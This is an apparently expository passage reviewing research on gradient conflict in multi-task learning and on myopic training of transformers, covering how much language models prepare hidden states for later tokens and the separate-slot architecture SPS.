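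Yu and colleagues' theorem gives sufficient conditions, including a minimum step size, for PCGrad to reach a lower total loss after one step than a plain gradient step would. On a quadratic loss, a plain step of that size would not lower the total, so the theorem covers only cases in which ordinary training is already overshooting. They report that opposed gradient directions, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature often occurred together in a neural network they trained on several tasks, and that PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning problems.

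If the gradients of the present and future losses are exactly opposed, PCGrad's projection removes both completely and training stops. In the earlier one-parameter example, PCGrad starting from $t = 2$ with small steps would stop just below $t = 1$ and never reach the best total, at $t = 0.75$. Yu and colleagues note that random variation between batches makes exact opposition unlikely in practice.

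Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed CAGrad to avoid this. It looks for the update $d$ that most helps whichever task improves least, but it keeps $d$ close to the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d \ \min_i \ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

With $c = 0$, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent. For any $c$ below 1 and a small enough step size, it provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss. The value of $c$ controls how strongly CAGrad protects the worse-off task. In the two-parameter example, the update with $c = 0.5$ still raises the first loss, but less than a third as fast as the average gradient would. With $c = 0.8$, a small enough step lowers both losses.

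### Whether removing conflict helps

In 2022, two groups compared methods like these with simpler training and found little benefit. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, minimised the unweighted sum of the task losses and used standard safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. None of the specialised methods consistently outperformed this approach. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods may work partly by reducing overfitting, which simpler techniques also do.

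Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, which they chose because they expected the two tasks to interfere. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent, which amounts to weighting the two losses differently, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. The results for PCGrad and the other specialised methods fell on the same curve, so a suitable fixed weighting could match each of them. Xin and colleagues also found that a coarse search for the learning rate could shift results six to seven times as much as a change of random seed. A new method can therefore seem better than its baseline only because the baseline was poorly tuned.

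A network four times as deep trained about as fast as the small network did with separate task gradients, and its trade-off curve was better for both languages. This fits Oesterheld's point that tasks compete because capacity is limited. Adding capacity can make a better compromise possible, whereas altering the gradients changes how training reaches one.

Defenders of conflict-removing methods argue that these methods might reach trade-offs that no fixed weighting of the losses can, because they change direction during training. Fixed weightings are guaranteed to reach every point on the best trade-off curve only when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), and neural network losses are not. Xin and colleagues looked for this advantage and did not find it. Defenders also argue that finding good weights by trial and error takes many training runs, which is a fair objection when nobody knows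 how much each task should count. The objection is weaker for language models, because the training objective already counts present and future losses equally.

Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, acknowledge that the role of conflict "remains a topic of debate" but treat it as a main cause of harm when a network learns several tasks jointly. They concede that giving tasks separate parameters wherever their gradients conflict makes transformers overfit. Their method measures conflict in the hidden states at each layer and adds small task-specific transformations or extra tokens there, and they report consistent improvements on image tasks. But the method increases the network's capacity as well as reducing conflict, so the improvements could come from either change.

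Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested more directly whether conflict predicts performance. They trained models on each of three image-classification tasks alongside different sets of other tasks. At each pass through the data, they measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the summed gradient. More conflict went with worse values on several measures of training, including how sharply the loss curved around the solution, but conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For classifying fish, the companion tasks that conflicted most produced the best accuracy.

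That result may only partly apply to pretraining. With small datasets, a model can fit its training examples less well and still do better on new ones. Language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text usually stay close, as they did in Xin and colleagues' French–Chinese experiments. So a conflict that slows training is more likely to worsen performance on new text too.

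A negative cosine shows that, at the current parameters and on the data measured, a small enough gradient step to reduce one loss would raise the other. It doesn't show how much either loss could improve if the network trained on it alone. A positive cosine can be temporary. Fifty et al. found that all their tasks seemed to help one another in the first steps, before the network began to specialise.

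### Imbalance and cancellation in language models

Gradient length is an equally poor guide to potential improvement. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied models with 3 and 7 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. One training mixture combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, and another combined basic arithmetic with two sets of harder mathematics problems. Each example in a batch was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture.

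In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the harder problems. Yet after the first half of training, arithmetic had the smallest gains in reward. In the other mixture, programming had the largest gradients and some of the smallest gains. The formula $g^2/2h$ from the previous section shows how this can happen, since the predicted improvement from a long gradient is small if the curvature is high.

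Wu, Samanta and colleagues then tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were longer. If length indicated potential gains, this should have raised average performance. Instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent on the mathematics mixture and from 62.0 to 60.5 per cent on the other mixture. The strategy was not always harmful, since one smaller model improved slightly on mathematics. Longer gradients tended to accompany faster learning within a single task, but comparing lengths between tasks failed to show where the potential gains were larger. Comparing present and future gradients is also a comparison between tasks. The experiments did not cover pretraining.

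For pretraining, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured conflict between individual tokens. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and recorded how the loss on each token changed between two points in training. Writing $\Delta\ell_i$ for the change on token $i$, they define interference as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\big|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\big|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

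If training lowers the loss on some tokens by a total of 3 and raises it on others by a total of 2, the net improvement is 1 out of 5 units of change, so $D$ is 0.8. A value of 0 means all the losses moved in the same direction, and a value near 1 means the increases and decreases almost cancelled.

In these models, the loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after about 5,000 steps. Around that point, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts net improvement tenfold. The average size of the loss changes on individual tokens also shrank, but this cut net improvement by a factor of only 1.5. Mircea and colleagues trace the interference to opposed gradients and call the result zero-sum learning, because training can lower the loss on some tokens only by raising it on others.

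After the slowdown, this conflict again did less harm in larger models but did not disappear. Averaged over parameters, their token gradients cancelled more, but they also had more parameters on which many tokens' gradients agreed.

Each of these cancelling gradients is the full gradient of a single token's loss, which mixes present and future signals, so their cancellation does not show a conflict between the two. Two gradients can oppose each other because one text uses "colour" and another uses "color", even when neither gradient involves preparing for later tokens. But the finding does mean that opposed gradients are normal for much of pretraining, so a negative cosine between present and future gradients would not by itself indicate anything unusual.

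### Comparing present and future gradients

Applying these measures to a language model requires separating the two gradients. An ordinary backward pass gives the total gradient. A second pass on the same text applies a stop-gradient to past keys and values, but still lets the gradient of each position's loss flow through that position's own key and value. This gives the present-loss gradient, and subtracting it from the total gives the future-loss gradient. The cosine, the size ratio and the distance from Pareto stationarity can all be computed from these two vectors. The whole procedure takes roughly as much compute as two training steps.

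In the trial-step test, a step along the future-loss gradient changes the parameters at every position, so rerunning the model would mix the step's effect on present computation with its effect on past states. To isolate the effect on present computation, each position in the updated model has to attend to the keys and values that the old model computed for earlier positions. The change in next-token loss then measures how much a step that helps later tokens worsens the present prediction.

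Wu, Morris and Levine directly measured the cosine between the present and future gradients, along with the gradients' lengths, over the course of training. They used Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters and public training checkpoints. The present gradient was consistently longer than the future one, from which they conclude that immediate prediction dominates training. It does dominate the push on the parameters, but the reinforcement-learning results give reason not to infer that it also offers more potential improvement.

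The present and future gradients have different lengths, and the total gradient must be at least as long as the difference in their lengths. The checkpoints were therefore not at exact stationary points on the text measured. Random variation between batches may explain some of the difference.

That variation can also distort the cosine. Suppose the true present and future gradients have length 1 and point in exactly opposite directions, and each batch adds unrelated noise of length 3 to both. The cosine on a single batch will then be about −0.1 instead of −1. Mueller and colleagues averaged their cosines over 200 batches, which makes the estimate steadier, but in this example it would stay near −0.1. Averaging the gradients themselves over 100 batches before taking the cosine reduces the noise to 0.3 and gives about −0.92. The average of the cosines describes the conflict in a typical training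 step, while the cosine of the averaged gradients approximates the conflict over the whole dataset. Computing the present and future gradients on separate batches prevents shared noise from creating false agreement or opposition.

A single cosine for the whole network can also hide conflict in some layers. If the two gradients point in the same direction in one layer, where both have length 10, and in opposite directions in another, where both have length 1, the overall cosine is 0.98. Computing the cosine separately for each layer would reveal the conflict. It is best to leave out the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into probabilities, as Monea and colleagues do. That layer serves only the present prediction, so including it would make the present gradient look longer.

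At a single position, the comparison is cheaper. In a linear layer, the gradient is the product of an error signal $\delta$ and the layer's input $h$. *AlphaToken* exploits this to compare gradients without ever building them in full:

$$\langle \delta_a \otimes h_a,\ \delta_b \otimes h_b \rangle = (\delta_a \cdot \delta_b)(h_a \cdot h_b)$$

The present and future gradients at one position share the same input, so their cosine equals the cosine between their error signals. This makes it practical to compare many positions and check whether conflict concentrates at particular kinds of token.

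It also helps to separate the future gradient by distance, because reducing the loss on the next few tokens may require different changes from reducing the loss several hundred tokens later. Monea and colleagues measured gradient sizes this way for up to 512 tokens ahead, averaging over eight positions in each of 1,000 documents. Taking cosines by distance could also show which parts of the future gradient conflict with the present prediction, since at a stationary point only the sum of those parts has to oppose the present gradient.

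## Training a model without gradients from future tokens

The future-loss gradient trains a model to prepare for later tokens. Researchers can study this preparation by training a model without that gradient and comparing it with an ordinary one, a method Wu and colleagues call myopic training. A myopic model still reads its earlier hidden states through attention, but the gradient from a later position's loss does not flow back through those states. Any feature in them that is useful at later positions is there because it helped predict the next token, either at its own position or at others that share the same parameters.

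### The procedure

In each layer, the current position computes its query, key and value from its own hidden state in the usual way. For earlier positions, the procedure copies the hidden states, applies a stop-gradient to the copies, and only then multiplies them by the key and value weights. With $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, the past keys and values are

$$\tilde k_j = W_K\,\mathrm{sg}(h_j), \qquad \tilde v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{sg}(h_j)$$

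and the output of attention at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\Big(e^{q_i\cdot k_i}\,v_i + \sum_{j<i} e^{q_i\cdot \tilde k_j}\,\tilde v_j\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ makes the attention weights add up to one. The rest of training stays the same. The stop-gradient changes only the updates, so a given set of parameters makes exactly the same predictions with or without it. Because every layer has the stop-gradient, it also closes the indirect routes by which a later loss could reach an early position through the positions in between.

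The stop-gradient comes before the key and value weights, so later losses still train those weights. The model can therefore learn how to look up and use what earlier positions contain, but later losses can't train it to put anything there.

Replacing the past keys and values in the same formula gives two comparison models. What Wu and colleagues call a local myopic model takes them from a separate, frozen model trained in the ordinary way. A "transformer bigram" model sets them all to zero, so each prediction depends only on the current token and its position.

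### Defining the gap and the bonus

An ordinary model minimises the sum of the losses $\ell_i(\theta, \dots, \theta)$, where the arguments are the copies of the parameters at positions 1 to $i$. Since minimising even one of these losses in the usual way rewards pre-caching, the definition of a myopic model holds the past fixed. Parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

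In words, if $\tilde\theta$ produces all the past states, no other parameters at the current position would predict the next token better, on average over positions. In symbols, the myopia gap is

$$\text{gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) \;-\; \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

To write out the bonus and the malus, give each position its own parameters and make the positions of the best ordinary model myopic one at a time, from first to last, re-optimising all the later positions after each change. Write $\theta^{(i)}$ for the best parameters at positions $i$ to $n$ once the first $i-1$ positions are myopic. The bonus at position $i$ is the change in its own loss,

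$$c_i = \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_{i-1}, \tilde\theta_i) - \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_{i-1}, \theta_i^{(i)}) \le 0$$

and the malus is the change in the later losses,

$$d_i = \sum_{j>i} \Big[ \ell_j(\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_i, \theta_{i+1}^{(i+1)}, \dots, \theta_j^{(i+1)}) - \ell_j(\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_{i-1}, \theta_i^{(i)}, \dots, \theta_j^{(i)}) \Big] \ge 0$$

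After the last step the whole model is myopic, so these changes add up to the gap.

The local myopia bonus needs only one optimisation instead of one for each position. It takes a particular trained model $\theta^*$, leaves its past states as they are, and asks how much better other parameters could do at the current position:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big] \ge 0$$

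By convention, this bonus is positive when the present prediction could improve, whereas $c_i$ is negative in that case. The local bonus also uses the past states of an ordinary model, while $c_i$ uses those of a model that is already myopic up to position $i-1$. The local bonus therefore measures how much accuracy an existing model gives up on the present prediction.

### Whether myopic training finds a myopic model

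Each update in myopic training improves the present computation given the past computation, but it also changes the past computation because the positions share parameters. Training therefore does not descend a single fixed loss. Wu and colleagues prove that it still converges to a myopic model if the step size is suitable and the loss, as a function of past and present parameters, meets three assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature everywhere. Its gradient must not change too abruptly. It must also have what they call forward bias, meaning roughly that the present parameters affect the loss more than the past ones do.

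A one-parameter example shows why forward bias matters. Suppose that when past positions use the value $x$, the best value for the present position is $0.5x + 1$. Myopic training then settles at 2, because 2 is the best present value when past positions also use 2. If the best present value were $2x + 1$, the only value with this property would be −1, and training would move away from it. Starting from 0, the parameter would move toward 1, but once it reached 1 the best present value would be 3, and the parameter would keep growing without limit.

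Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because past parameters affect a prediction only through attention, while present ones affect it through attention and the rest of the network. Like most theorems of its kind, theirs assumes convexity, which doesn't hold for neural networks. The theorem gives a reason to expect myopic training to work, but it doesn't guarantee that a given run has found the best myopic model.

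### Tasks that reward preparation

To check that ordinary training can produce pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that is hard to do without it. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ from a normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The model copies its input unless the switch is on, in which case it must compute the sum of ten sines, one for each of the last ten inputs. The function $\sin(10x)$ goes through nearly ten full waves between −3 and 3, so a small network needs a good part of its capacity to compute it. A two-layer model can compute the sine of each input in the first layer, even though this doesn't help the output at that position, so that the second layer at later positions only has to add up ten sines. Otherwise,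 the second layer has to read ten raw inputs and compute all ten sines at once.

The experiment used two-layer transformers and sequences of 64 positions. The table gives their Huber loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) divided by $p$, because only a fraction $p$ of positions need the sum.

| | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
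| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so myopic training achieved little at any $p$ and nothing at $p = 1$. Linear readouts from the hidden states supported the explanation. In the ordinary model, the first layer's output at position $n$ contained $\sin(10x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines, and the second layer's output also contained the earlier ones. The readouts could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because $\sin(10x_n)$ has almost no linear relationship to it.

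At $p = 0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten switches is on is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent. Ordinary training thus led the model to compute a value that it usually did not use. This probably reduced its present accuracy very little, because copying a number uses little of the network, so the task demonstrates pre-caching but not a sacrifice of present performance.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 124 million parameters, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order, padded all numbers to the same length with zeros, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The ordinary and myopic models were both almost perfectly accurate when the first number had at most three digits. When the first number had four digits and the second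 had eight, the ordinary model got 99 per cent of answers right and the myopic model got 26 per cent.

The myopic model was clearly worse, but scoring whole answers makes this difference look larger than scoring individual digits would. If errors were independent, a model that got 89 per cent of digits right would get only about a quarter of twelve-digit answers right.

Predicting another padding zero is easy, so a model could use those positions to work on the product. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to either five or ten. The longer padding improved the ordinary model but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 39 to 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model does no useful work during the zeros, while the longer input makes it harder to attend to the right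 digits.

In the forum debate on myopia, people predicted that models would do this background work during easy tokens. Preparing the product again sacrifices little present performance, because the digits of random numbers are unpredictable and the padding is easy to predict.

### GPT-2 on ordinary text

Most tokens in natural text are neither trivial nor impossible to predict, so preparing for later tokens is more likely to compete with predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained four GPT-2 small models from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of web text, truncating each passage to 64 tokens.

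| Model | Source of past keys and values | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own states, with the full gradient | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own states, with the future gradient blocked | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | The frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | None | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12, and the local myopia bonus is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 compared with the bigram model. It lowers the myopic model's loss by 1.93, about 94 per cent as much. Most of what later positions use is therefore available even if training never rewards a model for providing it. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain more than pre-caching does in models of this size.

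One reason may be that features that clearly help predict later tokens often help predict the next token too. The induction head that completes "Marta Kowalczyk" needs each position to record the token before it. In ordinary text, that preceding token also helps predict the next one, so a myopic model can learn to record it for that purpose alone.

The gap of 0.12 is still not trivial. When Monea and colleagues trained standard transformers, increasing the size from 379 million to 831 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.11. The two experiments used different data and text lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preparation lowers the loss about as much as doubling a model's size.

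The ordinary model predicts better overall than the myopic one because each of its predictions can draw on states that earlier positions prepared. The 0.12 gap is therefore the gain from preparation minus the present accuracy given up for it. Estimating the accuracy given up requires changing the present computation while keeping the past the same, as in the local myopic model. That model read the same past states but did not need to prepare anything for later positions, and this lowered the loss by 0.02. The reduction corresponds to giving the true token about 2 per cent more probability in relative terms, such as 3.84 per cent instead of 3.76.

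If the bonus in the formal split were also about 0.02 in size, the malus would be about 0.14. This estimate is rough because the two bonuses assume different pasts. The gap alone could not have ruled out a much larger bonus and malus that nearly cancel.

The losses at different positions provide separate evidence of a sacrifice. Wu and colleagues moved a window over a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of old books, and averaged the loss at each position in the window. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the first positions, but it soon did worse as the preceding text grew longer. Over the whole sample, its loss was 4.77, compared with 4.67 for the ordinary model. Neither model has much preceding text to use at the first positions, so poorer past states can't explain the ordinary model's disadvantage there. Wu and colleagues attribute it to computation that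 the ordinary model devotes to later tokens. Circuit sharing may also contribute, since the ordinary model's parameters have to support the use of prepared states even at positions where none are available yet.

If preparing for later tokens makes the current prediction worse, stopping it should sometimes help. Wu and colleagues suggest switching to a local myopic model for especially important tokens or near the end of a text. At the last token, preparation is useless because there are no later predictions for it to improve. With a bonus of 0.02, though, the average improvement would be small.

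### How reliable the bonus is

The estimate of 0.02 could be too low because it depends on how well a second network was trained. The definition uses the best possible parameters for the current position, so any network found by training gives only a lower bound. The second network started from random parameters and had to learn to read another model's keys and values. It was trained on at most 294 million tokens, about 2.4 per parameter, whereas Monea and colleagues use 20 per parameter as the benchmark for efficient training. Starting from the ordinary model's parameters might give a tighter bound, because the second network would then begin level with the ordinary model.

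The estimate could also overstate the sacrifice. The ordinary model had the same short training, so it probably had room to improve too. Some of the 0.02 may be improvement that further training would have brought without making later predictions worse, and that part would not be a sacrifice. The local myopic model also had good past states to read from the first step of training, while the ordinary model had to learn to produce them.

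Variation between random seeds also matters when the difference is this small. Wu and colleagues report one figure per model. In much smaller language models that other researchers trained for only 1,000 steps, the loss varied by about 0.1 between seeds. GPT-2 small probably varies less, but confirming a difference of 0.02 between two separately trained networks takes several runs.

The 64-token limit affects both measures. A text of that length is about two or three sentences, so the experiment could not detect preparation for the next page. In a longer text, more later positions could benefit from a given state, so preparation would count for more in the total loss and a larger sacrifice could be worthwhile. In the earlier one-parameter example, where the present loss was $t^2$ and the future loss $3(t-1)^2$, the best compromise raised the present loss by 0.56. With a factor of 30 instead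 of 3, the increase would be 0.94. But many distant tokens gain nothing from a given state, so the effect of longer real text may be much smaller.

### Larger models

Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of public language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model further, one in the ordinary way and one myopically, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. From 70 million parameters upward, the difference in loss between the two versions grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

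The dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so both versions of each model started from the same published checkpoint, which came from ordinary training. They therefore had the same loss at first. At a stationary point, the present and future gradients cancel out. Removing the future gradient lets the present gradient move the parameters away from that point, and features that helped predict later tokens begin to fade.

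The final difference therefore depends on how far this process went. If many prepared features survived, the myopic version still benefited from them and the result understates the true gap. If the model lost those features before it found good substitutes, the result overstates the gap. The training settings also changed with model size. The smallest models processed 512 sequences per update and the largest 64, so the largest made eight times as many updates, with a learning rate one-fifth as high. Both models in each pair used the same settings, so the comparison at a given size is fair, but the changes in settings could explain part of the trend across sizes.

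The 2023 forum post that distinguished the senses of myopia describes an experiment without the checkpoint problem. A group at the AI-safety company Conjecture trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, tuning the training settings separately for each architecture. Myopic training reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters, but the gap grew with size. The post gives no figures and presents the experiments as preliminary, with a warning not to treat them as strong evidence. The results agree with Wu and colleagues' two main findings, that the gap is small in GPT-2 and grows in larger models.

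A larger gap does not mean that larger models give up more present accuracy, because neither experiment measured the bonus at different sizes. Larger models may instead be better at preparing useful states and have enough spare capacity that this preparation barely reduces present accuracy. If the trade arises only from limited capacity, we would expect roughly this pattern, with the bonus shrinking and the malus growing as models get larger. Testing this would require a local myopic model at each size.

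### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also compared ordinary and myopic training on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. With ten random seeds for each method, the average loss was 2.53 ± 0.10 for ordinary models and 3.29 ± 0.02 for myopic ones. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap for GPT-2, although these models had only four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. If the gap grows with model size, it should have been smaller for these models than for GPT-2.

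The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues place the stop-gradient before the key and value weights, whereas Rofin and colleagues place it after them. With the later placement, losses at later positions can't train the model to convert past hidden states into useful keys and values, so the key and value weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. The query weights still learn from every loss, but the keys they are matched with aren't trained by later losses. The gap that Wu and colleagues measure is therefore the value of preparing past states, while Rofin and colleagues' gap also includes the value of learning to convert those states into keys and values that later positions can use.

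Training time may explain some of the remaining gap. The TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 steps, on about 66 million tokens including repetitions, so their losses depend on how quickly each method learns as well as how good it can eventually become. The myopic models had a much higher loss from early in training. If they were mainly learning more slowly, longer training would narrow the gap.

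The text may also matter, because characters and objects recur often in short stories, and simple language makes a repeated name easy to predict once the model has found its earlier mention. Circuits that copy from earlier text could be more useful there than in web passages. These circuits often need two attention layers to work together, which is difficult to learn under myopic training when the first layer's feature doesn't help with the prediction at its own position. On a synthetic task of this kind, Rofin and colleagues' myopic models reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent or more for ordinary models.

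Training the same small model with the stop-gradient in each place would show how much of the 0.76 comes from the key and value weights. Until someone does this, the TinyStories result is weak evidence that Wu and colleagues underestimated the value of preparation. It is even weaker evidence of a sacrifice, because Rofin and colleagues did not measure the bonus by training a model on frozen past states.

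### Later work

No one appears to have repeated the language-model comparison at a larger scale in 2025 or 2026, so the largest model with published results is a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023. The only estimate of the bonus comes from a 2019 architecture. Current models are far larger and train on much longer texts. Longer texts make preparation more useful, but larger models have more capacity to prepare without harming the present prediction, so it is hard to predict whether the bonus would be higher or lower.

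The closest recent result comes from a different kind of network. The model in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) stores a representation of each sentence in a memory that it can read when processing later sentences. Blocking the gradient where the model writes to this memory raised the model's perplexity on test text from 29.8 to 35.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.16. The model had 85 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and a training set of 30 million tokens.

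This increase is close to the GPT-2 gap, but the two experiments block different gradients. The memory model still receives the full gradient within each sentence and loses only the gradient between sentences. The result shows that training a memory on the losses of later sentences makes it more useful, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model gives up within the sentence it is writing to memory.

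Monea and colleagues studied the same competition by training models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, but they didn't block any gradients. They gave the models separate hidden states for predicting the next token and preparing for later ones, so that the preparation doesn't use the computation that makes the present prediction.

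## Separating next-token prediction from preparation for later tokens

If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for room in one hidden state, a model with a separate hidden state for each job should reach a lower loss. Monea and colleagues call this the state-prediction separation hypothesis, and in July 2026 they tested it by changing the transformer's architecture.

### Two slots for every token

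The design, called SPS, inserts a "predict" token after every text token. The text $x_1, x_2, x_3$ becomes $x_1, \rho_1, x_2, \rho_2, x_3, \rho_3$, where every $\rho$ is the same learned placeholder. Each text token now has an input slot and a predict slot, each with its own hidden state. The model predicts $x_{i+1}$ at $\rho_i$, and the training loss includes only the predictions made at predict slots.

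An attention mask, which determines which slots can read which, gives the two kinds of slot different lifetimes. The keys and values at input slots stay available to all later slots, but those at predict slots disappear after a window of $w$ tokens, normally 64. A query at step $i$ can therefore read

$$\{x_k : k \le i\} \ \cup \ \{\rho_k : i-w \le k < i\}$$

and a query at $\rho_i$ can also read $\rho_i$ itself. In the earlier example, the input slot at "Kowalczyk" can record that the previous token was "Marta" without using up room in the hidden state that predicts the word after "Kowalczyk".

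The mask also controls where the gradients go. A predict slot receives the gradient of its own next-token loss directly. Later losses reach it through attention, either from slots within the window or indirectly through other slots that attend to it. An input slot makes no prediction, so all of its gradient comes through the slots that attend to it. These include its own predict slot, so the present loss is still one of the many losses that train the input slot.

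Input slots and predict slots use the same weights, so SPS separates the hidden states but not the parameters. An update that helps at predict slots also changes the computation at input slots. The summed present-loss and future-loss gradients still cancel at the end of training, as they do in an ordinary model.

Processing two slots per token nearly doubles the computation for training. When the model generates text, it can process both slots in the same step, so it runs only 5 to 10 per cent slower and uses about 1 per cent more memory.

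### Lower loss at every size

Monea and colleagues trained standard and SPS models at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same 20 billion tokens, in the same order, from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. SPS lowered the loss on new text by 0.042 at the smallest size and 0.068 at the largest. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

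The standard models still had a higher loss than SPS after training on twice as many tokens, and the largest one needed 47 billion tokens to match the loss SPS reached with 18 billion.

SPS does less well against a larger standard model trained with the same amount of computation. With $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the best standard model had a loss 0.045 lower than the best SPS model. SPS moved ahead at about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations and led by 0.020 at the largest budget. But at those budgets the best standard model was the largest one trained, so an even larger one might have kept the lead. Kim retrained SPS independently and got a loss of 2.797, while a standard model with twice as many layers reached 2.756 using about the same computation. Separation is therefore not always the best use of extra computation, though it can still reveal competition within a model of fixed size.

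Most of the results come from single runs on one collection of text. However, Monea and colleagues trained the 131-million-parameter models with three random seeds, for 10 billion tokens each. The average gain was 0.050, far more than chance variation would explain. Kim trained models on the same collection with two seeds each and found a similar gain at that size. But Kim's gains stayed between 0.056 and 0.070 as the models grew from 11.5 million to 327 million parameters (excluding the vocabulary tables), so they don't confirm that the gain keeps growing with size.

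### How much comes from extra computation

SPS gives the model a second pass through its layers for every token, which could help even if the two jobs never competed. Earlier work had added tokens simply to give the model more computation before it answered. *Think before you speak* (2023) inserted copies of a learned pause token at random places in the training text and did not score the model on predicting them. At test time, it added pause tokens to the end of the prompt and ignored the model's outputs until the last pause token. Filler tokens, which carry no information, serve the same purpose.

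*Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (2025) used a layout close to that of SPS more than a year earlier. It repeated each token, used the repeats to predict, and then discarded their keys and values. However, it presented this as a way to add computation without using more memory. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) extended extra computation per token to models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters.

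Monea and colleagues trained two control models at every size to distinguish the effect of extra computation from the effect of separating prediction from preparation for later tokens. Both have the same two slots per token as SPS and predict at the predict slot. Delayed State keeps the predict slots for later tokens to read and discards the input slots after 64 tokens, so the slot that makes the prediction also has to store information for later. 2x Memory keeps both slots permanently. The table gives the reduction in loss compared with the standard model.

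| Parameters | Delayed State | 2x Memory | SPS | Delayed State's share of the SPS gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 131 million | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 60% |
| 379 million | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 64% |
| 831 million | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.067 | 67% |
| 1.678 billion | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 71% |

Delayed State uses the same amount of computation and lasting memory as SPS, so its gain estimates how much the extra pass helps without separation. The extra pass accounts for at least half of the SPS gain at every model size, and the remainder stays at about 0.02. The SPS gain therefore grows with size because of the extra computation, and these results give no sign that competition between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones gets worse in larger models.

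2x Memory tests whether SPS gains from having more stored information to read. It stores twice as much as SPS over long distances, but its loss is still higher, by 0.008 at the smallest size and about 0.02 at the others. In principle, it could imitate SPS by not attending to old predict slots. Its higher loss therefore suggests that serving distant tokens interferes with prediction at those slots, although attention over twice as many slots may also be harder to learn.

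A third control, Reverse SPS, swaps the jobs: the model predicts at the input slot and stores lasting information at the predict slot. Monea and colleagues tested it at 131 million parameters. It had a higher loss than SPS at every window size and broke down when the window was small, which suggests that it matters which slot does which job. One possible reason is that every predict slot starts from the same placeholder and must get its token's identity from the input slot.

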